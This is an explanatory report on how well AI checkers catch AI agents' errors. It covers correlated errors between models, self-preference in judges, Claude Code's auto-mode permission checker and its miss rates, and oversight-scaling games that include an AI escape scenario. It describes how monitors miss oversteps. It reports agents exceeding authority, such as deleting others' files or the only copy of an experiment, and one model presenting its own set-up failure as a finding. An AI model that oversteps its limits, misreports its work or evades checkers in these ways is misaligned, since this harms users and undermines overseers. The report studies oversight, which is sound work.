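The formula follows from the definition of covariance. If the agent scores 1 for each bad claim it accepts and 0 for each one it refuses, and the checker is scored the same way, their average scores are p₁ and p₂. The product of their scores on a claim is 1 only when both accept it, so the average product is FA. Covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, or FA − p₁p₂. It also equals ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Setting the two expressions for covariance equal gives the formula.

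For the shop, p₁p₂ is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The square roots are 0.3 and about 0.218, so the second term is about 6.5% times ρ.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Bad claims the shop pays | Share of the agent's 1,000 errors that the checker stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50 | 95% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 250 | about 75% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 500 | 50% |

The correlation can't exceed about 0.69 here because the checker makes only half as many errors as the agent. At that maximum, the agent has also accepted every bad claim that the checker accepts. False agreement can't exceed the lower of the two error rates.

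A correlation of 0.3 makes the shop's losses almost five times as large as they would be if the errors were unrelated. Unrelated errors rarely coincide when both are uncommon, so even a small overlap adds a lot. A vendor that tested this checker on bad claims in general could truthfully report a catch rate of 95% in all three rows, but the shop needs to know the catch rate on the claims its own agent gets wrong.

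### Would a model from another vendor help?

An obvious remedy is to buy the checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested something close to this with 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) and had 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether fixed claims from up to five datasets were true. The datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text follows from another, and the tone of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

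The comparison between families used probes rather than the models' written verdicts. Probes are simple classifiers that sort claims into true and false from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. One kind, called mass-mean, uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other fits a boundary by logistic regression.

Pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

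The formula explains most of this. About half of the false agreement came from p₁p₂, which stays the same however different the models are. Two of the families contributed only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. The mixed pairs therefore contained weaker checkers. Without those families, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes, the gain of about one point remained, but it disappeared when the comparison included only models of similar size.

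Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company that chooses two models carefully could do much better than one that just picks two brands. But companies that buy a checker usually get written verdicts and no access to activations, so these exact figures may not apply to them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied written answers on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face with 349 models and one called HELM with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard it was 42%, compared with about 13%.

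Models from the same company agreed slightly more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on HELM, after allowing for other features such as accuracy. Most of the overlap therefore remained even when the models came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A buyer who deliberately chooses a second vendor may still get a model very similar to the first vendor's.

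Measuring how often two checkers agree when both are wrong works for multiple-choice questions, but not for decisions with only two outcomes, such as whether to approve a refund. If both checkers are wrong about a refund, they must have given the same answer, so this measure is always 100%. Error correlation is the useful measure for these decisions.

The overlap also matters across organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm's model would gain less from applying to the others than the number of firms suggests.

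### Better models make more similar mistakes

It is hard to measure whether models are becoming more alike, because accurate models often give the same answer even when their errors are unrelated. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 25%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

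CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy on two-option questions would agree 82% of the time, because they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on another 1%. If two models with that accuracy agree 88% of the time, their CAPA is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Unlike some older measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

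Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after allowing for company and, where known, architecture. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

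When an agent and its checker become more accurate but their mistakes become more similar, fewer errors can get through even though the checker catches a smaller share of the agent's errors. Suppose each used to accept 20% of bad claims, with a correlation of 0.3 between their mistakes. Then 8.8% of bad claims would get past both. In a new generation, each accepts only 5% of bad claims, but the correlation has risen to 0.6. Now 3.1% get past both. However, the checker used to stop 56% of the bad claims the agent accepted, and now stops only 38%.

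Similarity also distorts the grades that one model gives another. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine AI checkers, which researchers usually call judges, mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

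All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody has yet found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing what the model can do.

Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer, and marks a right answer as wrong when it can't answer correctly itself. Judges in their study therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. An organisation that uses a cheap model to check a more capable agent could get false alarms in the cases where the agent is right and the checker would have been wrong.

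### Why nine AI judges can be worth two

If one AI checker shares too many errors with the agent, an organisation might try a panel of checkers that vote. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far AI judges fall short of that independence.

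His measure comes from survey sampling. If k votes have an average error correlation of ρ̄, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

The average of k independent votes has 1/k of the variance of a single vote. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ̄, because shared errors don't cancel out. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation (ρ̄) of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

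Three of his four tests used short texts that 100 people had already labelled, and he treated the majority label as correct. In the first two, the judges decided whether a statement follows from another text, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. In the fourth, RewardBench, which comes with fixed answers, they chose the better of two replies.

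| Test | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Even when all the judges agreed, they were wrong far more often than independent judges would have been. On MNLI, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On 51 items every judge was wrong, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer.

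Using judges from different vendors didn't fix this either. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different model families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Many of these texts are ambiguous, and Kohli chose a third of his items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 easiest items, where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The comparison with the best single judge is also a little unfair to panels, because nobody knows which judge is best without a set of correct answers.

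Other panels have done better. *SynthAVE* (2026), on automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and instructions. By Kohli's formula, these were worth about 2.6 votes, much like his nine, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, a far bigger gap than Kohli found. In that setting, adding another family helped much more than rewording the instructions for a model already on the panel.

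All these panels decided by combining votes. If a shop instead let any one of nine similar checkers block a refund, it might stop only a few more bad refunds while blocking many more honest customers.

### Building the checker differently

Perhaps language models share errors because they are all built in much the same way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared them with decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed set of permitted answers rather than text. The study tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the models graded work such as student essays and chatbot replies against written criteria, 5,003 judgements in total, and human labels supplied the correct grades.

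The study then took each decision model's 84 most confident mistakes on criteria with graded levels and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been about half, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and correct grade. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a judge built differently may still make the same mistakes.

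The correct grades are open to some dispute, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes on sets with several human raters were on cases where the raters disagreed. The Decider's training data also included labels from an OpenAI model, which may have passed on some of that model's tendencies. The Decider was an exception on the student essays, where the language models repeated its confident errors no more often than chance would predict.

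The overlap limited how much combining the two kinds of judge could help. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade, in which the cheap decision model settles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a language model. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence cut-off, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points with the cheaper language models. But it often cut costs by more than half, which might be a good reason for a shop to use a cascade, as long as nobody counts it as two independent checks.

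### When a model checks its own work

A checker built on the same model as the agent may also favour the agent's work, a tendency called self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Even judges whose answers ranked among the weakest did this, and knowing which model wrote each answer did not explain the preference.

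*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies mixed up bias and quality. A model that writes much better answers than its rival should prefer its own, and counting those preferences as bias makes a good judge look unfair. It is therefore important to compare the model's preferences with those of other judges.

Two problems could still produce the medical result. A judge might recognise its own style and rate it more highly. Or an error in the model might lead it to write a false claim in an answer and later approve that claim. Hiding the author's name would not fix the second problem, which would occur even without favouritism.

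Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate these influences by having models judge selections instead of written text. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and they were slightly biased against their own selections. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

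A shop can easily remove such labels, but written work may still reveal its author. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to guess which outputs were their own. Self-preference was stronger for outputs they recognised, and especially strong on programming tasks. So hiding the author probably works better for a short structured decision, such as "refund £1,900 to the original card", than for a long report.

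Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference bias and could make it worse.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's jobs. None of the models met the standard it expects of employees, and they preferred their own output to better human work. This preference doesn't measure what share of errors a model would catch, but a checker that can't recognise better work is unlikely to tell an agent what its work lacks.

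*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra might notice the mistake if it were instructed to look for faults in the set-up, but it would approve the report if it interpreted the failed runs in the same way.

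### Is a more accurate checker better than a more different one?

The formula strongly supports the view that an organisation should buy the most accurate checker it can and not worry about diversity. Suppose the shop's agent still accepts 10% of bad claims. With a checker that accepts only 2%, false agreement cannot exceed 2%, even if the checker shares all its errors with the agent. A checker that accepts 20% would match that only if its errors were unrelated to the agent's, but Gorbett and colleagues found positive error correlations in at least 89% of their combinations.

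The study's comparison of probes with written verdicts also suggests that greater accuracy explains the drop in false agreement. The written verdicts said "true" too often, so the study first adjusted them to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did. False agreement was then 13.3% for written verdicts and 9.1% for probes. Almost all the improvement came from p₁p₂, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The probes' errors were no less correlated than those of the written verdicts.

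That adjustment matters when comparing products. Without it, false agreement between written verdicts was 30.2%. A checker can also get a very low miss rate by flagging nearly everything, so the shop should compare candidates at the same false-alarm rate.

When two checkers are close in accuracy, the less accurate one can be better if its errors overlap less with the agent's. Suppose one checker accepts 5% of bad claims and its errors have a correlation of 0.60 with the agent's, while another accepts 8% with a correlation of 0.16. These are about the highest and lowest correlations that Kohli measured between two judges. The first checker lets 4.4% of bad claims through and the second only 2.1%.

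An organisation whose agent already runs on the best model available can't buy a more accurate one to check it, but it could give the checker different evidence. For example, a refund checker that can read the courier's delivery record may catch a false claim that two language models would both accept if they had only the customer's message. Ordinary software that compares the refund with the price of the order won't repeat a language model's misreading, but it can check only what someone has written a rule for.

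### What an organisation would have to measure

Published correlations come from exam questions, short texts and graded essays, so they don't show how the shop's own two systems would behave on refunds. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of judge and model against correct answers. The shop could do this by collecting past claims, having experienced staff settle each one without seeing any system's verdict, and running the agent and every candidate checker on the same claims. For each checker, it could then count the bad claims that the checker and the agent both accept, and the good claims that the checker would block.

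Measuring false agreement takes more cases than a manager might expect. If the true rate is 2.5%, a test with 200 bad refund claims would show about five false agreements. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which is too wide to distinguish most of the checkers discussed here. And if one claim in 100 is bad, staff would have to examine about 20,000 to find 200 bad ones. Planting known errors takes much less work, but planted errors resemble the mistakes that staff have already thought of.

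Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared mistakes that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two checkers each accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false one. The shop could ask both systems, separately, whether a refund meets all its rules and whether it breaks at least one.

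The test gives only a minimum for false agreement. Suppose two checkers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The test finds only those six, because in the other four at least one checker rejected the true claim and so did not contradict itself. If both checkers confidently judge 61 to be larger, the test cannot distinguish them from two checkers that are right. With written verdicts, adjusted for the checkers' tendency to say "true", the test found between 30% and 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. It finds the least with checkers trained to be consistent, which an organisation would otherwise prefer. The minimum is guaranteed only if every pair contains one true claim and one false claim.

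The shop also has to decide which agreed cases staff should recheck. In the same study, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by how unsure the less confident probe was. About 23% of the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with about 10% of all accepted claims, so it makes sense to start with low-confidence cases. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, so rechecking only doubtful cases would miss many of the mistakes that both systems make with confidence. Some of the rechecks should therefore be a random sample of everything both systems approved. Only that sample gives a fair estimate of how many bad refunds are getting through.

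The shop should also remove any label showing the checker which model made a decision, and repeat the test whenever a vendor updates either model. Updates could make both the agent and the checker more accurate and still leave the checker stopping a smaller share of the agent's mistakes.

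## How many errors do AI checkers catch?

The best measurements of how many errors AI checkers catch come from coding agents, because software companies have already replaced much of the human approval of these agents with AI checkers, and outside researchers have tested several of the checkers. Auto mode, the automated check in Anthropic's Claude Code, has been the default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

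### How auto mode decides

Most of the agent's actions never reach the checker. Anthropic explains that the agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing, and can also run commands that the user has specifically allowed in advance. Edits to files inside the project skip the check too, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review or undo a change. The checker judges everything else, including commands to the operating system, web requests, changes outside the project, and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

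Anthropic gives an example from its own incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Under auto mode, the checker would receive the request and the commands, but not the list the server returned.

If the quick first pass flags the command, the reasoned second pass checks it against more than twenty default rules, covering actions such as destroying data, weakening security and skipping a required review. It then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action. It should block the deletion, because the request was vague, the command was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job. After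 repeated blocks, the user makes the decisions instead.

A separate scan looks for hostile instructions in whatever the agent reads and warns it about them. By August 2026, Anthropic had also given the checker more information, such as whether code the agent is about to send would go to a public or private destination. The checker should never approve some actions, such as sending passwords to an outside address. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

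### Miss rates from 17% to 93%

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how the checker did on two sets of real actions. The first was 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, and the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The second was 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. An employee had refused each of these at the time, or someone had flagged it afterwards. The checker missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

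In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the checker's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

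Later versions did better in some tests. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the checker with invented attacks. The checker missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use.

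Independent researchers found far more misses. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine technical work, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. The requests make the user's goal clear but leave open which items the agent may touch, how far it may go or how risky the work is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that overstepped, and the published figures imply that it wrongly blocked about 19.8% of the acceptable ones.

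Part of the problem was that the checker never evaluated file edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of the 253 actions. But even among the 160 actions it did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer software on the same 128 requests. It compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own agent and checker.

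| Product | Misses | False alarms | Misses with explicit limits | False alarms with explicit limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the checkers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Codex blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an action was forbidden. The table doesn't rank the products reliably, because each checker judged its own agent's actions and the samples are small. Verdicts also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

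### Why the figures differ so much

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between 17% and 81% to the choice of cases. Anthropic used actions from its employees' everyday sessions, while AmPermBench consists entirely of requests that omit something important. Anthropic's 52 cases could also make the checker look better than it is, because they include only oversteps that someone noticed, and a checker might well miss the same ones that employees missed.

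Unclear authority explains most of the misses in the November study. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, and the agent tried to delete another person's files. According to the answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the user had never said so. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No checker could have worked out the rule from the information it had, though a careful colleague might have asked whose files the agent was about to delete.

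Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating what the agent could touch. For the experiment files, it allowed the agent to delete only files that were in the development area, belonged to Alex and were part of one piece of the software. On the same actions, misses fell to between 8% and 26%, and false alarms fell too. When the agents started again with the extra sentence in their instructions, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

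Clear limits therefore helped the agents as well as their checkers. But the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A company would have to write its own rules, and the study doesn't show what happens when they are incomplete. Some checkers also gave a clear rule too little weight. Codex's checker rates authority and risk separately, and it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk.

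Beno (2026) found a similar effect with written policies in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. The study gave 23 models short rules, such as one against permanently deleting data, then added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. The examples raised every model's catch rate, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. The decision model Jev caught 98.2% of hazards with the examples, up from 89.3%.

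Beno also found that, with the short rules, Jev's false-alarm rate was only about 2.5% per rule. But Jev checked each action against 23 rules, and 30.6% of harmless actions set off at least one and were interrupted. The examples cut this to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of checker, and AI models wrote both the cases and the labels, so the catch rates may be higher than a customer would see.

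AI agents make mistakes about authority even when permissions are explicit. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell who may give them an instruction. It used 135 pairs of scenarios, and a model passed a pair only if it handled both scenarios correctly. Ten leading models passed 5.8% of pairs on average when they had no information about authority. When they could see where each piece of text came from and what the user was allowed to do, they passed 49%, but still failed 37% of the legitimate requests.

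Missing context causes another kind of error. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that sees only commands can't tell whose job it is. Using a common procedure with several models, Yang and colleagues found that checkers given the rules missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they saw only commands, and 4% when they also saw the results of earlier commands. Anthropic's checker doesn't see those results, which makes this kind of mistake harder for it to catch. Seeing the results didn't help checkers that weren't given the rules. They missed 58% of all forbidden actions without the results and 62% with them.

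Sometimes a checker cannot tell from a command whether it will do harm. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, but the command ran a program that was harmful in one task and harmless in the other. They gave one AI checker the full conversation. Harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the checker blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the checker a short report of what had changed before it decided. Harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and false alarms to 1.0% of the safe ones.

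Replacing the checker in Claude Code's auto mode with this method cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the checker in both versions, so these figures don't measure Anthropic's own checker. The method works for changes to files, which software can undo. The online shop could test a change to its customer database this way, but not a refund, because it can't take the money back once it's sent.

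Finally, the groups decided in different ways which actions were wrong. Anthropic mostly relied on what its employees had refused or flagged. Yang and colleagues report that Ji and colleagues used labels from a language model. Yang and colleagues used a fixed list of the items that each task allowed the agent to change. A fixed list gives consistent answers, but if the checker allows a change outside the list, it counts as a miss even if the user would have been happy with the change. Miss rates are therefore comparable only between tests that define an error in the same way and give the checker the same information.

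### What a 0.4% false-alarm rate means in practice

The table converts Anthropic's rates into numbers of actions by assuming that 20 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, though the true share is unknown. It also shows the results if the checker stopped after its first pass, which missed 6.6% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones on the same test sets.

| | First pass only | Both passes |
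|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | about 19 | about 17 |
| Harmful actions missed | about 1 | about 3 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 850 | about 40 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 29% |

The second pass prevents about 800 false alarms and lets through about two more harmful actions. About seven in ten blocks are still mistakes. These mistakes matter less in Claude Code, where the agent usually finds another way to do the task and the user may never notice, than they would in a company where a person had to investigate every flag.

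Precision would be about 4% if only two actions in 10,000 were harmful. If the 20 harmful actions all resembled the ambiguous ones in AmPermBench, the checker would miss about 16 of them. To use these figures, a company needs to know how often its agent oversteps and how clearly its staff write instructions.

### Errors in documents and reasoning

Researchers who study document checking usually plant errors in real documents and count how many a model finds. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 488 Chinese technical standards with 7,306 planted errors, about 15 per document. Some errors were misplaced sections or inconsistent terms, and others changed how binding a requirement was, for example by replacing "shall" with "may". Two experts and three trained graduate students found 83% of the errors,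 while the best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 52%.

The same models found many more errors when the researchers divided up the work. Some copies read the whole document, others each looked for a single type of error, and ordinary software scanned for things like faulty numbering. A last stage checked and merged the results. The share of errors caught rose from 51% to 73% for GPT-5.5 and from 29% to 57% for Claude Opus 4.8. A company that tests a checker only by asking a model to review a document could therefore underestimate how many errors it can catch.

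Models can also find more errors than people and still be less useful. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), He, Gu and colleagues planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. GPT-4o, an older model, had the best overall score of those tested.

| Type of error | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by people | GPT-4o's precision | People's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
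| General, such as an impossible date | 79% | 61% | 39% | 83% |
| Financial terms and rules | 52% | 45% | 43% | 85% |
| Reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 57% | 44% | 28% | 85% |

The F1 score, which combines catch rate and precision, was 48% for GPT-4o and 64% for people. Scores fell as documents got longer, from about 40% at 2,500 words to 17% at 50,000. GPT-4o wrote the planted errors and helped filter them, which may have made them easier for it to find. The study did not test the leading models of 2026, so its results are more useful as a warning about precision than as a measure of current ability.

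Omissions are harder to notice than errors in what a text says. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on flawed explanations of images. The models found every contradiction in all five attempts, but they found only 42% of omissions even once in five attempts. People also had the most trouble with omissions. For the online shop, this suggests that a checker would notice two conflicting delivery dates more reliably than a missing photograph. Ordinary software could require the photograph instead.

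Mathematical proofs offer a stricter test, because a proof is either valid or not. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small models missed errors 13.3 percentage points more often than leading ones, with almost the same false-alarm rate. But a small model caught different errors when given different instructions. Across twelve sets of instructions, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, found all but 3 of 140 errors. Running all twelve on every proof would probably raise more false alarms too.

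How a question is asked can matter for strong models too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on very difficult mathematics, asking for a verdict on every step generally helped stronger models find the first error but could hurt weaker ones. GPT-5 was the best of the commercial models at the time. Several others could judge individual steps fairly well but were much worse at finding the first error.

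### Finding the mistake in a long record

An agent's work may run to hundreds of steps, and the final result may not show what happened during them. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. The researchers also found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that had passed their final test. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. In one run, the agent deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space.

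To test AI checkers on such records, the researchers selected 1,423 runs, labelled the first mistake in each failed run, and asked six leading models to find it. The first mistake is the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. The best scores were 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, and the models did worse on longer runs. They were better at judging whether a run had failed at all, but each either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones.

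The benchmark has no directly comparable human score. However, two people who labelled the runs independently agreed well on where the first mistake occurred, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People with enough time can evidently do this task, but few companies could afford to pay someone to read every record so closely.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, found that AI checkers scored even lower on agents that search the web and write up an answer. They divided 1,000 records into about 12 segments each and asked models to mark the faulty ones. Models that simply read the whole record found the first faulty segment in 10% to 16% of cases.

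A more methodical check raised the best score to 24%. It listed the claims that the agent had relied on, looked for the evidence behind each one, and traced which later steps depended on unsupported claims. On the easier records, it raised the share of faulty segments that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found from 22% to 67%. The checker was much better at recognising that something had gone wrong than at finding where the problem began.

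Scores that count only exact matches may make models look worse than they are. *AgentAtlas* (2026) reports that models did much better when an answer one step away from the label also counted as correct. Some models may have picked the step where an error became visible, while the label marked the decision that caused it. A manager who only needs to know which part of a record to read could accept that difference, but software that undoes everything after the first mistake needs the exact step.

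### Does checking keep up as agents improve?

A company that upgrades its agent may leave its checker weaker than the agent it supervises. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one model tries to catch another. Players try to identify a hidden opponent in Mafia, and a judge decides which side is right in a debate. The other two games involve finding hidden faults in code and stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company.

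The researchers rated each model in both roles with the Elo system, which comes from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

G is the overseer's rating in the game and H is the rating of the model it oversees. The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then estimated how ratings in each game rise with a model's general ability.

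They used these estimates to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of stages, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in finding faults in code and 9.4% in the escape game. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

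Adding stages helps only up to a point, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose a task favours the overseer enough that it wins half the time against a system 400 points stronger, and both sides' game ratings rise as fast as their general ability. Two stages of 200 points would each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together. Four stages of 100 points would each succeed 85% of the time, or 52% together. If the task gave the overseer no advantage, a single 400-point stage would succeed 9% of the time, and two 200-point stages would both succeed 6% of the time.

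The type of task also affects which side gains from better models. In the debate game, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained almost nothing. In the code game, greater ability helped the model that planted the fault more than the model that looked for it. These were simplified games with models from 2025 or earlier, and the supervised model was told to win, so the percentages don't predict how often a company's checker would fail. Some newer models are better at avoiding detection in tests.

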